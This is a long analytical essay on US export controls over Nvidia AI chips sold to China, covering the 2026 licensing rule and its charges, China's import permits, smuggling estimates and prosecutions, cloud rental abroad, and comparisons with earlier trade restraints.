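The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." A payment of 15 percent of export revenue looks much like such a tax. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids the government from charging fees for considering licence applications.

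One possible defence of the payment was that Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan and could go to China without touching American soil, so they might not count as exported "from any State". A weaker defence was that Nvidia had agreed to pay, so nobody had "laid" a tax on it, though a company that can't sell without paying has little choice. Calling the payment a fee would have been harder, because in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court held that a harbour charge based on the value of exported cargo was a tax, not a fee for services.

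A court could have tested these arguments only if someone had sued. Nvidia was the obvious plaintiff, but it preferred paying 15 percent to selling nothing. Voluntary export restraints had survived in the GATT's grey area for much the same reason.

For the H200 the government collects its money at an earlier point in the chips' journey:

1. The contract manufacturer TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.
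2. Nvidia brings them into the United States, where customs collects a 25 percent tariff.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample.
4. Nvidia exports the chips to China under licence.

The January 2026 licensing rule doesn't mention the charge, but it makes the detour through the United States necessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States, and the laboratory must test the chips there. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial.

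The Constitution allows import duties, so the tariff avoids the most direct objection. But the government can no longer use the geographical defence, because the chips now leave for China from an American state. A challenger could argue that the tariff is in substance an export tax, since it falls on chips that enter the country only to leave again. Customs normally refunds most of the duty on re-exported goods, so the tariff would raise little money if that refund applied.

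Whatever its legal status, the tariff gives the US Treasury a share of any quota rent, whereas Hong Kong's government let its textile firms keep theirs. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If customs valued them at their sale price, the tariff came to about $600 million. But the tariff is due when the chips reach the United States, and the Chinese buyer may not yet have permission to import them, so someone has to bear that cost if the sale falls through.

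### The January 2026 rule and its moving ceiling

The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, and it often determines how fast the chip can run a large model.

| Chip | TPP, approximate | Memory bandwidth, GB per second |
|---|---|---|
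| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Limit in the rule | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |

The TPP limit is less than 1 percent above the TPP of AMD's chip, so the bureau evidently set it to fit existing products. A chip that meets the limits still needs a licence, which officials may refuse.

For the 50 percent ceiling, the rule compares the total TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau with the total TPP of its American shipments, from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. For a single model, the result is the same whether one counts TPP or chips.

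Suppose a company sells two chips that qualify. It applies to export Chip A in March, then applies to export both Chip A and the newer Chip B in September.

| Invented figures | Chip A, March | Chip A, September | Chip B, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped to US customers since launch | 400,000 | 500,000 | 40,000 |
| Ceiling for China and Macau | 200,000 | 250,000 | 20,000 |
| Already exported there | 0 | 150,000 | 0 |
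| Still available | 200,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

American customers bought another 100,000 Chip As between March and September, which raised the ceiling on sales to China by 50,000. The company cannot use the remaining quota of 100,000 Chip As to sell Chip B, although textile exporters could often move quota between categories. If sales to China reached the ceiling, China would have a third of all the Chip As in the two markets.

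The ceiling counts American sales from a product's launch, so slower sales slow its growth but never lower it. If American buyers abandoned Chip A in September, the company could still ship China 100,000 more. The ceiling is therefore looser for older chips with long American sales records than for new ones. That may be deliberate, since it keeps China behind. A boom in American demand also lets more chips go to China. The steel ceilings of the 1980s moved with the American market too, but in that case the United States was the importer.

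### Who certifies what

The exporter supplies nearly all the evidence, some of which it must first obtain from the Chinese buyer.

| Condition | Who provides the information | Check named in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Exporter | Independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment |
| 50 percent ceiling | Exporter | Bureau confirms it by methods it chooses |
| No delays or lost factory capacity for US customers | Exporter | Same |
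| No military or other barred use | Exporter | Same |
| Screening of remote users | Chinese buyer, through the exporter | Same |
| Physical security | Exporter, describing the buyer's arrangements | Same |

The laboratory check is the most rigorous. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee, and it chooses which chips to test. But Nvidia has little reason to lie about the speed of a chip it sells by the hundred thousand. The greater risk comes after delivery. The bureau promises only to "routinely confirm" the "relevant elements" of what it has been told, and does not commit to visiting anyone. American officials also need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to inspect a site in China.

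Screening covers both the buyer and people who use the chips over a network. The exporter must list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and the buyer must keep out blacklisted companies and military users. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the learned numbers that make a model work) to anyone not named in the licence, unless the bureau agrees. Alibaba, for example, rents out computing power and has published the weights of many models. Read literally, the rule would stop it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s. The rule includes no method for American officials to find out which chips had trained a model.

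The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. It cites three unnamed people. If the report is right, officials had less time to check the claims that no laboratory could test.

### China's import permits

By May 2026 the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Hardly any chips had shipped by 14 July, when Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the "very small quantity" he described included chips sent to Hong Kong. American licences were evidently not the main obstacle,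 since the number of licensed buyers was growing, as *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found.

China began to let some chips in that summer, issuing permits case by case. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. In July The Information had put the total that Beijing might approve at fewer than 200,000 chips. If all ten companies had the full American allowance, that total would be less than a fifth of what the United States allowed them to buy.

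Beijing's condition makes Hong Kong a convenient place for the chips. It lies outside the mainland, but Morrison Foerster notes that American export law treats it as part of China, so a licence for China can cover it. A Chinese company that wanted to keep its H200s in Malaysia instead would face the presumption of refusal that still applies to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Together they would have about 9.5 billion TPP, twelve times what the diffusion rule would have allotted a middle-tier country for three years. On the mainland, several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

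The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, about a third of the list price of a weaker Nvidia card that Chinese companies were ordering at the same time. H200s cost considerably more than that card, so $2.4 billion would have paid for fewer than 200,000 of them. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales, other sellers had brought in some of the chips, or the unnamed sources have the number wrong. If the chips are all licensed exports, the 50 percent ceiling implies that Nvidia had shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

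Keeping chips out made those already in China more valuable. By the end of October a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Rising demand for AI probably explains some of the increase. But companies with import permits could buy chips at Nvidia's price while others had to buy from middlemen, so much of the quota rent went to whoever Beijing favoured, as it does under an ordinary import quota.

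On 17 November Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. The stockpile would have been a commercial reason to stop under any chief executive, and the company was also under political pressure. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

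The dispute in Washington has continued since shipments stopped. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that the senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an investigation after Huang's resignation. At the start of December, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to face Senate questions about the sales (Scripps News, *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny*, 2026). The January rule remains in force, so Nvidia could apply to resume shipping.

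### Approved buyers with empty offices

The New York Times investigated two of the approved companies in November. Its report also appears in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Reporters visited the listed address of New Matrix, which the Commerce Department had cleared to assemble Nvidia's chips into AI servers, and found an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the agency that manages the industrial park had no record of it.

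New Matrix was 17 months old. According to Chinese corporate records, its owners have ties to a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for businesses associated with the fund. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026) reports that the second company, Maginfra, shares patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. About two dozen companies were licensed, according to that summary of the investigation.

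The findings are strong evidence about the quality of the review. The January rule requires a description of the buyer's physical security, but reporters learned more about New Matrix by going to its address. American customs teams had used the same method on suspected textile factories twenty years earlier. An empty office doesn't show where any chips went, however, and a young company may register an address before moving in or use somebody else's factory. Ties to a blacklisted firm also don't automatically bar a buyer, especially while the United States is suspending its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms.

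Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the newspaper she doubted that either the department or Nvidia was doing the necessary "due diligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Under the rule, the department has no sale to lose but relies on information collected by Nvidia, which loses a sale if it finds a problem.

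### Chips made to fit the limits

Nvidia designs chips to fall just under the performance limits. Japanese carmakers also adjusted their products in response to export restraints, but they upgraded their cars rather than lowering the specifications.

The H20 shows how precisely a company can design a chip to fit under a limit. Its TPP is about 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed but gave it faster memory than the H100, which has more than six times the TPP. Running a model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the H20 was better at that work than one would expect from its TPP. The licence requirement of April 2025 took account of memory bandwidth, as does the January 2026 rule.

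The 50 percent ceiling makes this tactic harder above the older thresholds. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have no American sales, so the ceiling would allow no sales to China. The bureau's summary also limits the rule to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, although the amended regulation does not repeat that condition. A company might still try to sell a new chip with a TPP of 20,990 in both countries.

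The ceiling does not cover chips weak enough to stay outside the licensing rules. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export controls. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, about fifteen times Nvidia's licensed sales in the previous quarter. If each card had a fifth of an H200's performance, 3 million would match the Hong Kong stockpile.

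That comparison makes the cards look more capable than they are. Training a large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly, and spreading the work over five times as many chips slows it down and uses more power. The cards are better suited to running models, because companies can divide that work into separate jobs. The cards are also still on order, and Beijing could hold them up as it did the H200s.

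### For and against selling

Kessler argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write code for its software, which makes it harder for them to switch to a Chinese supplier. Every chip they buy from Nvidia also deprives a Chinese competitor of revenue. In April, Huang similarly called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

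This argument works only if China cooperates, but Beijing restricted the H200 to avoid that dependence. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of the chips to train models but wanted them to favor Chinese processors for running the models. On those terms, Chinese chipmakers keep a protected market, and companies use American chips for work that Chinese ones cannot yet do well. Supporters could answer that Beijing would be unlikely to restrict the chips if they posed no threat to its own industry. That is a fair point, but it is a better reason to offer the chips than to expect China to buy enough of them to matter.

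Critics object mainly that the H200 helps China train better AI models, including for military purposes. Reuters says Chinese alternatives have yet to match the chip's capabilities. The administration can reply that it still withholds Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and that the ceiling limits China's supply of each licensed chip to half of America's. The first reply is stronger, because half is a large allowance when American companies buy so many chips. Beijing's permits have kept imports down so far, but American officials cannot count on that continuing.

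Some critics also object to the charge itself, arguing that paying 25 percent does not make a dangerous sale safer and that there is no security reason to tax a harmless one. An economist might answer that many sales fall between dangerous and harmless, and that a charge discourages the least valuable of them. But then the rate should depend on the risk. The government charged 15 percent for the H20 and 25 percent for a chip with nearly seven times the TPP, and it arrived at the first figure by bargaining.

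## How restricted AI chips have reached China

Smugglers had brought several hundred thousand restricted chips into China, by the best estimates, before it let in its first licensed H200s in 2026. In the largest alleged schemes, the chips travelled through Southeast Asia under false papers, much as mislabelled textiles once did. Chinese companies have also used restricted chips without importing them, usually lawfully, by renting computing power in countries such as Malaysia.

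### Estimates of the smuggled total

The most complete estimate comes from *Diversion and resale*, published on 29 April 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. The number of physical chips was lower, at about 466,000, because many were newer models more powerful than the H100.

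Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories over the same period. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's AI computing power, with a range of 19 to 57 percent. The central estimate of smuggled computing power is also three times that of all the H20s China imported before the United States restricted them in April 2025.

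Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One method starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI found alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and press investigations, totaling 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000.

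The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggled computing power has been detected, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at similar rates. Two cases also account for 89 percent of the alleged computing power, one involving servers from the American company Super Micro Computer and the other involving the Singaporean company Megaspeed. Prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in either case.

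Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of dealers inside China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adds roughly a fifth for buyers who bypass dealers. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Journalists can count dealers because many advertise. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* found restricted chips for sale on Chinese social media in 2025 and quoted a distributor as saying there was "no shortage."

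Advertisements are poor evidence of quantity, however, because several dealers may advertise the same chips, and some may advertise chips they only hope to obtain. For an earlier estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS (2025) warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

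Epoch AI combined its two results by averaging random draws from each. Averaging narrows the range, which is reasonable if the two methods go wrong for unrelated reasons. They use mostly different evidence, since the five cases that appear in both account for only about 3 percent of the alleged computing power. But each method still depends on a guess about how much smuggling it misses.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a third estimate in the same H100-equivalent unit. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to that unit.

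| Thousand H100-equivalents smuggled (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103 (13–599) | no estimate | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The yearly figures are medians, so they don't add up exactly to the totals. The three estimates are close, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk built its estimate on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to count dealers. If CNAS misjudged the resale market, all three are wrong in the same direction.

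Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy 128,000 H100s at $25,000 each, about a fifth of the central estimate.

The gap is in the direction one would expect from smuggling. A trader has good reason to mislead Malaysian officials about a shipment's destination but less reason to hide the shipment from Chinese officials, because China does not outlaw the sale of chips that the United States restricts. The gap could also have innocent explanations. China generally records imports by where they were made, so a server made in Malaysia and shipped first to a dealer in Singapore could appear as an import from Malaysia in China's figures but as an export to Singapore in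 Malaysia's. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

None of these sources gives a leakage rate, which also depends on how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Smuggling replaced 22 percent of the lost direct shipments if the controls cut them by 3 million H100-equivalents, and 66 percent if the cut was 1 million.

The estimates also stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks smuggling roughly tripled that year, partly because the United States had restricted the H20, but is unsure what happened next. American rules have since loosened and prosecutors have broken up several smuggling networks, both of which should reduce smuggling. But the high price of H200 servers on the Chinese mainland in October 2026 suggests that smuggling was still very profitable.

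Records show that Chinese universities blacklisted by the United States have bought Nvidia chips (Yang, 2026). C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, also used Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes acquiring restricted chips directly. Such records are more reliable evidence of who wanted the chips than of how the chips reached China.

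### The main prosecutions

The largest case involves Super Micro servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges brought in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three had a Southeast Asian company pose as the final user of servers they intended for buyers in China. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that the defendants also deceived Super Micro's compliance staff.

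Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). On 8 December prosecutors charged another man, Shuwei Shao, with taking part in the scheme. The Department of Justice alleges that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The department also says that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems (AFP, 2026, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*).

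The table lists the main American cases in the order the charges or pleas became public. Everything in it is an allegation unless a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Period | Value | Places the goods passed through | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese nationals, Los Angeles | October 2022 to July 2025 | not given | Singapore, Malaysia | Charged August 2025 |
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | at least $160 million exported or attempted | Hong Kong and other destinations | Both pleaded guilty October 2025 |
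| Liaw, Chang, Sun and Shao, New York | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw awaits trial, Chang and Shao are fugitives |
| Three defendants, Thai route | not given | millions of dollars' worth sought | Thailand | Charged March 2026 |
| Greg Lui of EarthMade Computer, California | 2023 to 2024 | over $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Arrested October 2026 |

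The Los Angeles details come from *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* provides the Texas details, and its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes the Thai route. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) covers the charges against Lui, which Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) describes at greater length.

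The dollar values measure different things, so adding them up would be misleading. In the Super Micro case, $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the Southeast Asian company bought. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They say most of the rest followed the same route, but don't specify dates. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China.

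The headline figure in the Texas case, $160 million, is far higher than the value of the chips that reached China. At $25,000 a chip, $160 million would buy 6,400 H100s, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 that reached China, based on Hsu's plea agreement. The $160 million includes attempted exports, and the United States seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the wider investigation.

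Lui's case is relevant to Epoch AI's assumption that three-quarters of the smuggling trade is still hidden. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but the charges became public five months after the estimate, and Epoch AI's list does not include Lui's company. The list therefore missed at least one large alleged scheme. But $300 million would buy at most about 12,000 H100s, which would add only 4 percent to the alleged total. It would take many more cases of that size, or a few as large as Super Micro's, to bear out the assumption.

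### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, which runs data centres in Southeast Asia, was two years old in November 2025 and had by then imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion or more, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

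EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to American authorities quoted in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The government confirmed a criminal investigation only in November 2026.

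American law enforcement officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling in the indictment of 8 December, apparently for the first time (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, including some with ties to the Chinese military, and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. The indictment charges three people but not Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

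The new charges also suggest that Epoch AI's total may count some chips twice. In April, Epoch AI added together the chips from Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case because it thought they were different firms with different suppliers. They may well be different firms, but the indictment now ties Megaspeed to the same alleged conspirators, and some of Megaspeed's missing chips may have been in those Super Micro servers.

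Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. The Justice Department says smugglers sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China in the weeks around that statement.

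That does not show that Huang knew the denial was false. But he also told the committee that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes, so Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-ship list. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so within weeks of the denial it had enough evidence to justify cutting off a large customer.

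Nvidia's current position is narrower. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. That could be true even if every estimate of smuggling is correct. Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers, which sell them on to data centres, and Huang told senators that the leaks probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". This explanation fits the Super Micro case better than the Megaspeed case, because Megaspeed reportedly bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia.

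Huang also wrote that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", yet he testified that he had learned in 2025 that it might be. The two statements are compatible, since he could have known of the suspicion without believing it. Neither shows how much suspicion Nvidia required before it would stop a sale.

The hearing attracted attention partly because Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive who some American officials believe was connected to Chinese intelligence. He denies giving her confidential information, and Beijing dismisses the espionage allegations. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

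### Renting chips in Singapore and Malaysia

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips that never enter China. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia servers there, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking whether a Chinese company had evaded American controls.

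If the report was accurate, the engineers may not have broken American law. Export controls apply to the chip, and an exporter could lawfully send one to a Malaysian company. The exporter would have needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, but a Chinese company that rented time on a Malaysian company's chip received only the results of calculations. In April 2026, Epoch AI described such renting as generally permitted if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes a stricter view of some earlier deals, but lawyers dispute that view.

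Renting could easily provide more computing power than smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers worldwide could rent about 9 million H100-equivalents of American-designed chips. Renting 7 percent of that would give Chinese companies as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. But renters can lose access if the owner ends the contract, by choice or on the American government's orders, and a military user would have to send sensitive work to somebody else's computers.

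The November 2026 rule makes it harder to rent chips on a large scale, but its threshold of about 760 H100s applies separately to each data centre or linked group. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in total, without any operator crossing the threshold. The rule also works through the supply of chips, so officials have less control over an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

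Congress could regulate chip rentals directly. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House first passed in 2024, would extend the Export Control Reform Act to people who use controlled chips remotely from another country. That would remove the main legal doubt about the bureau's authority, but officials would still have to find out who was using the chips. ChinaTalk argues that the United States can't enforce even its existing policies unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks do.

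Senators of both parties seem to want tighter rules. At the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and called this "unacceptable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott grouped remote access with smuggling, although much of that access was probably legal at the time.

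### How well enforcement works

American investigators have become better at building cases, but they usually build them after the chips have been shipped. The Los Angeles defendants allegedly exported chips for almost three years before prosecutors charged them. Lui was arrested about two years after the last shipments in the indictment. *5G CATS* notes that investigators in such cases worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records, often long afterwards. When customs caught textile fraud late, it could still deduct the goods from China's quota, but a restricted chip that reaches China keeps working there even if the person who sent it is punished.

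Inspections can also fail. Super Micro audited the Southeast Asian company's stock in August 2025. The Department of Justice alleges that the defendants had filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas after sending the real servers to China, and later used some of the replicas to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector learns very little from finding the right number of boxed servers unless someone switches them on, whereas a textile inspector could learn a lot from a locked factory or a missing sewing machine.

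Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, and the court can fine Hsu's company twice what it gained. But these penalties deter only people whom American courts can reach. The Justice Department lists Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, and Shao, a Chinese citizen, as fugitives. Dealers inside China face even less risk, since their trade is legal there.

Nvidia has promised to do more of the checking itself. It has created a board committee on export controls, appointed the new posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and developed software to help detect smuggled chips. These steps are welcome but late, and they do not change the company's incentives. Nvidia sold Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of hardware before it stopped, and stricter compliance would have lost it some of those sales.

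Much therefore depends on the countries the chips pass through. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and the government planned tighter rules (Fortune, 2025). That July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, so in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where servers would end up.

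Malaysia and Singapore lack an incentive to stop diversion that exporting governments had under a voluntary export restraint, when diverted goods could use up their own quota. Both countries risk losing access to American chips if they do too little, and the licence requirements the United States imposed on them in November 2026 make that threat more credible. But Malaysia also wants to attract data centres, some of which depend on Chinese customers, and its export permit does not apply to chips that stay in the country and serve those customers over a network.

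## What the cases share and where AI chips differ

The table compares the older restraints with the recent controls on chips and chipmaking tools. It omits the diffusion rule's national allotments, which the United States never enforced.

| Case | What the limit counted | Who enforced it | Main route of leakage | Measured size | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, 1957-2004 | Square yards or their equivalent | Exporting governments, later with US customs | Outside suppliers, then false origins | No reliable estimate | Quotas on more countries and fibres, stricter origin rules |
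| Steel, 1969-92 | Tons, later also market shares | Producers' associations, then governments and US customs | Outside suppliers, dearer steel | Leakage rate of roughly 4 to 26% in 1971 | Limits by product, agreements with more countries |
| Colour televisions, 1977-82 | Sets | Exporting governments | Taiwan and South Korea, then factories in the United States | Leakage rate of roughly 63 to 69% in the first year | Agreements with Taiwan and South Korea |
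| Shoes, 1977-81 | Pairs, by type | Exporting governments | Other Asian suppliers, finishing in Hong Kong | No reliable estimate | Certificates of origin from Hong Kong |
| Cars, 1981-94 | Cars | Japan's trade ministry | Dearer models, factories in the United States | 1.3 million cars built in the United States in 1990 | None aimed at the leakage |
| Memory chips, 1986-91 | Prices | US Commerce Department, Japan's trade ministry | Brokers in third countries | Unknown | Production cuts, US tariffs |
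| Chipmaking tools, since 2023 | Types of machine | Dutch and Japanese governments | Models left off the lists | Unknown | Longer lists |
| AI chips for China, since 2022 | Performance per chip, since 2026 also a share of US sales | US Commerce Department | Smuggling, remote access | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | Wider licence requirements, prosecutions |

Only steel and televisions have even a rough leakage rate, so the eight cases cannot all be ranked by leakage. They still provide evidence on whether leakage grows with the number of alternative suppliers, whether a limit on units leads exporters to ship better ones, and whether governments widen a restraint after each leak.

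### Alternative suppliers

Leakage seems to grow with the supply available elsewhere. Shoe factories could expand faster than steel mills, and few European carmakers could offer a substitute for a small Japanese car. But how quickly outside suppliers can grow matters more than how many there are, since Taiwan and South Korea alone replaced most of the missing Japanese televisions. Tsao doubted that other countries would completely take over the market share that Taiwan and South Korea then gave up, so this kind of leakage can run out.

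Tsao's price estimates for televisions support the same conclusion. The agreements raised American prices by 0.4 percent in the first year, when Taiwan and South Korea could still ship freely, and by 4.1 percent in the third, when limits covered all three countries. However, the estimated cut in imports was smallest in the third year, so it is hard to explain why prices rose most that year.

Memory chips fit this pattern badly. American buyers had few alternatives to Japanese DRAMs, yet within months brokers were getting around the price floors by reselling Japanese chips cheaply. A shortage of rival producers limits third-country supply but does not prevent transshipment, which requires only a price gap and a willing middleman. The same is true of AI chips, since most of the smuggled ones are Nvidia's own.

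### Better units, or more of them

Steel and car exporters shifted towards more expensive products when restraints limited the number of tons or units they could ship. Tsao thought the steel restraint might have been tighter if it had limited value as well as tonnage.

South Korean shoes are an exception. Their average value rose under the American agreement, which could have meant either better shoes or quota rent. De Melo and Winters (1989) separated the two in *Price and Quality Effects of VERs* by applying price indices to detailed Korean export records for 1974 to 1985. They found that the restraint raised prices significantly, but quality did not improve and may have fallen slightly. Perhaps the separate quotas for each type of shoe left less room for upgrading than a single ceiling would have.

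Controls on AI chips mostly limit performance rather than quantity, which encourages buyers to order more of the weaker chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an earlier prediction that buyers without high-end chips would look for ways to use larger quantities of lower-grade ones.

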